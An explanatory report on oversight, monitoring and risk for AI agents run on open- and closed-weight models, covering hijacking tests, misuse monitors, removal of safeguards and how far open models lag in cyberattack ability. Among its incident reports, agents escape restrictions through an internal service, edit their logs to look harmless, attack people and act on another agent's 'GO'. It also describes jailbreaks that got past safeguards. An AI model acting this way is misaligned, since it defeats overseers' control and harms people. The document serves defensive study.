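Few deployers can run a day-long task 1,000 times. Blocking the worst actions, or requiring a person to approve them, is usually easier than proving that the controller will never take them.

A hijacking test should plant instructions in every kind of material the agent will read, with a harmless action standing in for the attacker's goal. Public attacks are enough to reject a weak controller, but before accepting one, the deployer should have specialists tailor attacks to that model and scaffold, and try each attack several times. In CAISI's 2025 experiment, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%. The average rose no further because some tasks were much harder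 to induce than others. Tasks also differ in severity, since running a stranger's program is a more serious failure than sending a harmless email, so the deployer should record results for each task separately.

To test whether an agent will use unauthorised means, the deployer must give it a task that it cannot complete within its permissions and leave a forbidden route in plain view. For example, the agent might need a file it has no permission to open, while a nearby note contains a working password for it. A good controller stops and reports the problem. The deployer should run the test with and without an explicit rule against using other people's passwords, to see whether written rules change the agent's behaviour. Only the agent's actions should count, because Mythos 5 attacked people while acknowledging, when asked, that this would harm them. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise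 testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model has noted that the environment is simulated.

The restrictions also need testing. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet but left them one internal service, which they used to get out. Before an agent starts work, security staff should list everything it can reach, including services it shares with other agents, and try to get out by those routes themselves. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, a rule that would suit most deployments. An agent should also have its own accounts, with access only to what the task needs, so that a mistake or hijacking cannot spread to everything its owner can open.

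These results apply only to the setup the deployer tested. CAISI warns that its findings on GLM-5.2, especially those on security, might not hold for copies that other companies host. A deployer should repeat the tests after retraining, compressing or rehosting an open-weight controller, after a provider updates a closed one, and after any change to the scaffold. Even after good results, it is prudent to start the agent with permission only to read and to propose changes, and to let it make changes by itself only once people have reviewed enough of its proposals to know what it gets wrong.

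## Who can watch, correct and stop a running agent

Testing before deployment misses some failures, so someone has to watch the running agent and be able to stop it. Who can do this depends largely on who runs the model, because whoever runs it receives the task history at every step and can refuse to answer. The developer or a partner cloud company runs a closed model, while a hosting company or the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work) runs an open-weight one.

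The table compares the same agent, with the same scaffold and tools, under three arrangements.

| | Closed model, developer's service | Open model, hosting company | Open model, deployer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the activity | Developer and deployer | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Who can filter it | Developer and deployer | Host and deployer | Deployer |
| Who can ban a user | Developer, from the model; deployer, from the agent | Host, from its own service; deployer, from the agent | Deployer, from the agent |
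| Who can repair a flaw in every copy | Developer | Nobody; the host can repair its own copy | Nobody; the deployer can repair its own copy |
| Who can withdraw the model | Developer | Nobody; the host can stop serving it | Nobody; the deployer can stop using it |
| Who can inspect its internals | Developer and anyone it admits | Anyone who downloads the weights | Anyone who downloads the weights |
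| Who can keep a version unchanged | Developer | Host, or a deployer that downloads a copy | Deployer |

Real services do not always fit these columns. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes that the developer of an open-weight model often hosts it too. The developer can then watch and ban customers of its own service, but not people who run the model elsewhere.

The developer of a closed model may still see customers' data when they buy the model through a cloud company. Securosis (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with only one data setting, which shares the customer's data with the model's developer.

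A host may also watch open models less closely than closed ones. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days to check it for abuse, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

Whoever runs the model can halt the agent's loop by refusing the next request. This does not stop anything the agent has already started, such as a script still copying files or a job scheduled for midnight. Only someone who controls the machines and accounts the agent uses can stop those, and in all three arrangements that is usually the deployer.

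### Why a release cannot be undone

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two of OpenAI's models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

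The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but owners of the old version must choose to install it, and anyone exploiting the flaw has no reason to. Removing the old version from download sites can still slow its spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The Institute adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement.

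Owners can also remove an open-weight model's refusals. A developer teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights in post-training, and anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again. Filters supplied with the model are even easier to avoid, because the owner can leave them switched off. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes tests of 21 popular open-weight models in which researchers got around every model's built-in safeguards by modifying it.

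Published refusal rates describe only the unaltered model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyber attacks, but none of ten longer agent tasks that required it to develop an exploit. CAISI tested only misuse through prompting, and it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Closed models' safeguards fail too. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests in which US government auditors got past the safeguards of four leading closed services. But when the developer of a closed model learns of such a failure, it can strengthen the safeguards for all its users at once.

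### Safeguards meant to survive release

The most promising lasting safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained this way never acquires the knowledge, so someone who alters it has to teach it the subject, rather than just remove its refusal to use what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out material related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

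By comparison, Casper and colleagues know of no defence added after initial training that has withstood more than several hundred training steps by outside testers trying to undo it. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the filtering research, describes filtering training data as more than ten times as effective as such defences. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

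According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a relevant text in its prompt. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps of retraining may take little time or money, so it is unclear how much a filtered model's resistance to retraining would deter a determined attacker.

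These limits probably matter more for an agent's controller than for a chatbot. A controller can often search the web for whatever its training left out. It also needs to understand software to repair it, and much of that knowledge is useful for attacking software. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems of filtering.

A developer can also release a model in stages, for example by offering it as a service and watching how people use it before publishing the weights. Moonshot had the chance to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whether or not it did. Before publication, auditors with full access can also try to alter the model as an attacker would. The UK AI Security Institute considers these audits and data filtering two of the most important measures available. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing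 it against hostile retraining before release.

After a model's weights are released, researchers can trace copies through marks hidden in the weights or statistical similarities between models. This can help show where an altered model came from, but it does not let anyone switch it off.

### What closed providers have caught and missed

Closed providers use their monitoring to find and ban users who break their rules. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyber activity. Nobody knows how many offenders went unnoticed, so the number can't be used to work out what share of misuse Anthropic catches.

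Anthropic's report on misuse up to August 2026 includes evidence that strong filters help protect a model but can also move the activity to models with less protection. Staff at Z.ai tried to get Claude Fable 5 to solve hacking puzzles, whose solutions they could use as training data. They gave up when Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

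The same report describes misuse that lasted for weeks. Criminals used one customer's stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying account, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing requests with those of the keys' owners. In both cases, a provider checking whose account the requests came from would have seen a legitimate customer.

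Safeguards within the model were also uneven. Anthropic describes two cases in which people linked to Chinese police and state security used Claude for surveillance. In one, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In the other, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

Outsiders sometimes find misuse that a provider has not made public. Knobloch, in *Claude*, describes an intruder who used Claude to steal tax and voter data from Mexican government agencies. The company Gambit Security revealed the activity, which began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. OpenAI said that it had banned the intruder's accounts and valued Gambit's outreach (Claims Journal, 2026).

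A provider may ban a customer too late to stop what the customer has built. Anthropic banned a customer, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped Claude from helping with further development, but the finished platform ran on local models, so it kept running and no model provider could monitor it or turn it off.

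### What open weights offer a deployer

A deployer that runs its own controller can keep its logs private, which matters for work with medical records or trade secrets and for security work. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that after the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face had to stop using commercial services to read its own breach logs. Running a model on the company's own machines keeps such logs in-house and avoids provider filters that could misclassify the attack code in them as a new attack.

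The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers cannot change or retire. A deployer that holds the weights therefore never has to repeat its tests because of a provider's update. The model's flaws also stay the same, so someone has to follow reports of new weaknesses and decide when to replace the model.

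Renting an open model does not give the same assurance. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests for Kimi to Claude and returned Claude's answers. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. These customers could not have known which model was controlling their agents, and some of them sent passwords and confidential code to a company they had not chosen. Deployers that need to be sure which model they are using should run it on machines they control.

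Outsiders can study an open-weight model's internals without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and the UK AI Security Institute has a team whose work partly depends on access to weights. A deployer could build a monitor that reads the model's internal activity as well as its text, though few deployers have the expertise.

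But private logs only help if someone reads them. A deployer that runs the model on its own machines takes over all the monitoring that a closed developer would do. It also has to protect the weights. The law firm Akerman warns that an employee with access to them could remove the model's safety training. The deployer should limit who can change the file and check regularly that it still matches the original.

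### What a deployer can do with any model

A deployer's most reliable safeguards run in the scaffold or the operating system, independently of the model, so they still work if the model makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it.

The first step is to limit the agent's permissions to what its task requires. An agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries needs to read delivery records and draft replies, but it has no reason to export the customer database or change a price. If its account cannot do either, the deployer does not have to predict every reason the agent might try. The permissions should also expire when the task ends, so that a forgotten script cannot use them later.

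An isolated environment limits what an agent can reach when it runs code. The deployer can give the agent a disposable copy of the files and a list of permitted internet addresses, then inspect the changes before applying them to the real system. This works well for software and documents. It is harder when the agent has to act outside the environment, because deleting the copy doesn't undo a payment or an email.

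Actions that are hard or impossible to reverse need a person's approval. The scaffold should hold each one until approval arrives through a channel that no agent can write to. In OpenAI's July incident, one agent treated another's "GO" as permission. The person should see the exact action, such as the amount and the account number, as well as the agent's explanation, which may be wrong. The deployer should not require approval for other actions, because people who have to approve hundreds of harmless steps are likely to stop reading them.

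Logs should record every prompt, tool call, result and approval, including those of the workers. The scaffold should write the logs to a place the agent cannot change, since an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AWS advises customers to watch for shifts in how people use their applications and says they can add their own checks on the model's inputs.

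Another model can monitor an agent by reading its logs as it works. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of such a monitor on about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some records a user had divided a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others an attacker had hijacked the agent through a tool's output. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing performed best. Given one harmful record and one harmless one, they gave the harmful record the higher suspicion score 95% of the time for divided goals and 99% of the time for hijacking. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation did so only 52% of the time for hijacking, barely better than guessing.

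Recognising a harmful record is easier than raising the alarm at the right moment. The researchers also checked whether the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harm was complete. All the monitors did poorly on this measure when the user had divided up the goal. A late alarm is useful for an investigation but does not prevent the harm.

False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Pramod and colleagues allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless records. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of those and flags 10% of the harmless tasks would raise 999 false alarms.

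| Harmless tasks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

At the 10% rate, staff would have to examine about 111 false alarms for every real one, so it makes sense to combine a monitor with approvals. After an alarm, the scaffold could hold the agent's next irreversible action for review while letting the agent continue with harmless work.

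Finally, the deployer needs a way to stop the agent and has to practise using it. As well as closing the chat window or blocking the controller, staff should cancel the agent's passwords and keys, end its running programs and scheduled jobs, and stop any workers it has started. They should keep the logs and a copy of the environment to find out what happened. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the service itself and customers responsible for those on their own side, so a deployer can't assume that its host will take these steps.

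A drill shows how long staff take to stop an agent. If they need ten minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds will take another 120 actions before it stops. If some of those actions could be irreversible, the scaffold should limit how fast the agent can take them, so that staff can intervene in time even when they respond slowly.

### An open controller with closed workers

These arrangements can overlap within one agent. Suppose a company runs an open-weight controller on its own server to send payment reminders to customers. For difficult steps, the controller calls closed models from two providers, A and B. One customer's file contains a hidden instruction to send the whole customer list to an outside address, and the instruction hijacks the controller.

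The controller splits the attacker's task as it would any other. It has A's model write a database query that exports all customer records, and B's model draft a short email to go with an attached report. A local program runs the query, and a local mail tool sends the result.

| Who | What they receive | What they could detect | What they could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | A request for a database query | A suspicious query, or unusual activity on the account | The hidden instruction and where the records are going |
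| Provider B | A request for a short email | Wording that looks fraudulent | What the attachment contains and whether anyone authorised it |
| The controller's developer | Nothing | Nothing | The whole task |
| The company | The full log | An export that the reminders don't require, and an unknown recipient | Anything the scaffold does not record |

Neither provider has a good reason to refuse, because companies export records and email reports every day. The evidence of an attack is in how the steps connect, which only the company can see. The company could stop the attack without a monitor by giving the controller's account access only to overdue invoices and letting the mail tool send only to addresses already in the customer database.

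The company could send the providers the full task history with each request. The providers' filters might then detect the hidden instruction, but the company would lose much of the privacy it gained by running its own controller. It is probably better to keep the history in-house and run a monitor there.

The problem is worse when the person running the controller intends harm, because that person holds the complete log and only the providers might intervene. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people may use different models at different points in an operation. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo says that this gives investigators "just a glimpse" of how people are using any one model. In the cases Nimmo's team found, people typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with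 other models. OpenAI could therefore see some of the planning, but no provider can see it when the controller is an open-weight model.

A provider can still connect requests from the same customer. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping a record of what each user has obtained across sessions and raising an alarm when the pieces add up to something harmful. The method relies on a single user identity, and the paper leaves activity spread over several accounts to future work. The record also cannot include pieces that came from another provider or from the open controller itself.

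Providers can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. Anthropic uncovered a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to keep up conversations and other companies' models for narrower jobs, such as handling images. It banned the accounts it had linked to the network and shared its findings with the other companies. This worked because Claude was the central model. If the operators had run an open model on their own machines in that role, each provider would have seen only a narrow job, and none could have switched off the controller.

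A ban would still hurt the operators, because a small controller such as Orchestrator-8B can do much worse without workers like GPT-5. But the operators can look for another provider or use open-weight workers, and a ban will affect them less as open-weight workers improve.

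## When dangerous autonomy reaches open models

A closed provider's filters and bans protect people only until an open-weight model can do the same harmful work. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable model that nobody monitors. This argument could apply to any dangerous ability, but the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, where testers can count how many steps of an attack a model completes.

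Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use such a period. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because it could by itself build complete exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They think the head start ended with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. NIST dates GLM-5.3's launch to August 14 and the release of its weights to two weeks later, so defenders had a little under five months before the weights were public.

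Whether that was long enough depends on how fast people install fixes. Whether GLM-5.3 had really caught up depends on the kind of attack.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

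The average step reached shows the gap more precisely than the number of completions does. In a joint assessment by the Institute and CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The closed models had also completed the attack earlier. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

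A well-defended network would be harder to attack than the one in The Last Ones, where nobody is watching for intruders, no security software is running, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also starts from inside the network, and the designers built in a route to the end. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and supplies the initial access. However, the Institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested. An attacker might get further by adapting a model or helping it past a step where it was stuck.

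GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. As the Institute points out, the step count doesn't show why. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of the machines and passwords it had already found. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. This suggests weak planning, since the model seems to have the separate skills, but the Institute has only a few simulated networks and treats them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. A tester could start the model at step 12 with a clear summary of everything it had found. If it then made progress, planning was probably the problem.

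It matters to defenders whether an open model stalls because it plans poorly or because it lacks a skill, since an attacker can improve planning without waiting for a new model. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, a better scaffold nearly doubled one open model's success on household tasks. A better scaffold could also fix a stall caused by poor planning, but a missing skill would probably require more training.

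Open models have already become better at long attacks. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, says in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that six months earlier an open-source model would "just get lost" on a long, complex task. He says cheaper models can now overtake the leading ones if given more time.

Running a model for longer is affordable. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and repeated runs are little use if they all stop at the same obstacle.

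### Building exploits

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a different part of an attack. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. The early stages include crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution).

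Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Its score came entirely from the earlier stages, because it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 could complete an attack on a weak network, at least occasionally, but couldn't finish any of these browser exploits, so a low score on ExploitBench doesn't show that a model can't do damage elsewhere.

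GLM-5.3 came much closer to the closed models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's September test, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the hosting company Donweb. The difference could easily be due to chance.

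GLM-5.3's results on whole attacks are less impressive than its results on building exploits, where it nearly matched Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This is a generous standard, since one success counts however many attempts fail. The result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading models. There is no similar evidence that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at attacking whole networks.

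### Estimates of the cyber lag

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber attacks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February 2026, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

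DeepSeek V4 Pro falls outside that range. It matched a model released five months earlier on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work even when it came out. Its lag on that test must therefore have been more than seven months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on Epoch's cyber index in October. Epoch used a different model and different tests from the Institute, so this does not show that the lag grew after the Institute's estimate. Anthropic's exploit test implies a shorter lag of less than five months. Z.ai's training may have improved exploit-building more than other cyber skills, in which case Epoch's and Anthropic's figures could both be right.

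The Institute warned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3's exploit results suggest that open models matched at least part of those jumps within the usual time.

### Fixes that reveal the flaws

Firefox and many other open-source projects publish security fixes in their code before the updates containing them reach users. This delay is called the patch gap. During it, an attacker can study a fix, work out the flaw behind it, and attack people who are still waiting for the update.

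In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox in this way. The model built web pages that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened them. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12.

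The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Including early trials and a realistic test environment, the Firefox work cost more than $100,000. Ament and colleagues spent a similar amount on Chrome without producing a working attack. Their attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks should be harder.

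Mythos Preview could already do similar work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that it built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and another 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though the Windows source code is not public. GLM-5.3's six out of six isn't a better result, because GLM-5.3 could look through all the fixes for each version and its exploits only had to read a file, whereas Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits ran the attacker's code.

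These experiments expose a weakness in the preparation argument. The fixes that defenders publish during the preparation period also show attackers where to look, and attackers with an open model can now act on them within days. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment and goes out in the next weekly update, which everyone installs at once. An attacker who needs two days would finish before the update 71% of the time, and one who needs 12 hours would do so 93% of the time. With daily updates, the two-day attacker would never finish in time, but the 12-hour attacker still would half the time.

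Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. This is awkward for open-source projects, which normally work in public, but it prevents attackers from using an unreleased fix as a clue.

### How much preparation is left

Suppose L is the lag in months and T is the time from finding a flaw to having the fix installed everywhere. If defenders find a flaw on the first day of the preparation period, they finish with L − T months to spare. They will find most flaws later than that. If they find them at a steady rate throughout the period, the share they fix in time is

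(L − T) / L

The table uses the shortest and longest lags in the current estimates. Patching times differ widely between organisations, so the ones here are assumptions.

| Time to patch | Time to spare, 4-month lag | Time to spare, 7-month lag | Flaws fixed in time, 4-month lag | Flaws fixed in time, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 75% | 86% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 25% | 57% |
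| 6 months | None (2 months late) | 1 month | 0% | 14% |

With a four-month lag, cutting the patching time from three months to one raises the share fixed in time from 25% to 75%. Keeping the patching time at three months and lengthening the lag to seven raises the share only to 57%. Defenders also have more control over their own patching than over when Chinese developers release models. An organisation with equipment it cannot update gains nothing from the preparation period unless it can isolate or replace that equipment.

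If Project Glasswing's defenders had found 10,000 flaws at a steady rate over the 4.7 months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and each had taken three months to patch, they would have fixed about 3,600 by then. The other 6,400 would still have been open somewhere.

Finding flaws sooner would also help. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects in which a team of agents that shared information found 266 flaws, while a team whose agents worked separately found 21. The team that shared information used about four times as many tokens, so it found roughly three times as many flaws per token. If defenders found every flaw in the first month of a four-month lag, they could patch them all in time even if each patch took three months.

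Another preparation period has already begun. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November 7, 2026, OpenAI had announced that the model had found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and developed 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel. OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability "Critical" under its safety framework. A lag of four to seven months would bring a comparable open model between early March and early June 2027. It could take longer, because past lags tend to understate how long open models will need to match the newest closed one.

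### Delaying the weights or weakening the model

Z.ai tried to give defenders extra time. When it launched GLM-5.3, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote an observer who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

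Adding two weeks to a four-month lag would only raise the share of flaws fixed in time from 25% to 33%, assuming patching takes three months. The restriction was also temporary, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits.

Z.ai's safeguards did little in later tests. Fasano and colleagues got around them with simple techniques in 64–100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's researchers had a similar experience. When they described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise, neither the model nor any company hosting it, including Z.ai, refused.

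AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot instead reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks. This is hard to check because NIST's list of CAISI's work includes assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Based on Moonshot's own early benchmark results, Ament and colleagues thought the model might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at work like the Firefox attacks.

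Even if the reduction worked at release, it may not last. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with more post-training, so the company must have made the reduction after the initial training. As Casper and colleagues noted, safeguards added at that stage have not survived much hostile retraining. Anyone who wants the older model's abilities can still download Kimi K3.

### The dispute over added risk

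Critics of these releases emphasise that nobody can recall the weights, so a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. Test results also support their case. In the joint UK and US assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the UK AI Security Institute got past these refusals by asking again.

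In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions are better evidence of interest than of success. Axios also reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack provides little evidence about open weights in particular, because an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

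Supporters of open release answer that defenders need these models too. When the safeguards on leading US models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A company under attack has no time to apply for special access. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

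Outside scrutiny of open models can also help defenders. Ament and colleagues were able to study the patch gap with a model that anyone can obtain, and Mozilla fixed a flaw as a result. Their work illustrates this benefit as well as the danger.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether attackers or defenders benefit faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders. A browser maker can protect hundreds of millions of people with one update, whereas a hospital with old equipment may take months to install an existing fix. Ament and colleagues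 decline to say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

Supporters also argue that open models add little risk because criminals already misuse closed ones, sometimes using stolen API keys for weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics' related objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Mythos-level ability was not confined to the defenders in Project Glasswing even before GLM-5.3 came out.

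GPT-5.5 still came with filters, and OpenAI could ban people who misused it. The added risk from an open model is how much more harm an attacker can do with it than with the best alternative. For tasks that closed models already help with, the added risk may be close to zero. It is probably larger for building exploits, where simple techniques worked on GLM-5.3 but failed on safeguarded Claude models.

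According to Donweb, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that no attacks happened. When criminals run an open model on their own machines, investigators have only the traces left on the victim's systems, which may not identify the model. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose model had broken in.

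The added risk also depends on the attacker. A skilled group that can already write exploits, or steal access to a closed model, mainly saves time and money. Someone without those skills gains more, and Ament and colleagues designed their Firefox test to imitate such a person. But getting the attacks working took experts and a six-figure budget. The $1,000 figure is therefore closer to the cost of the next attack for someone who has obtained a working setup than to the cost of a beginner's first attack.

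## How governments and developers set rules for open and closed agents

A rule for AI agents can bind the developer that trains the model, the host that runs it for others, or the deployer that puts the agent to work. The developer of a closed model usually hosts it too, so one set of duties covers both roles. Publishing the weights separates these roles. The developer may be in a country where the rule has no force, dozens of companies may host the model, and a deployer with its own servers has no host. Most rules so far bind developers.

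### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, a category that includes any language model able to control an agent. Developers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, they can skip the documentation but not the policy or the summary.

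They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models must notify the Commission during development and take steps to make the models safe and secure, even if they are open-source.

Some open-weight licences don't qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a licence fails if it permits only research, or if it requires a further licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. Kimi K3's licence has a similar threshold based on a host's revenue, so Moonshot probably cannot claim the exemption. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which has no such limit.

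The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers seldom publish that number, but a common estimate is

calculations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

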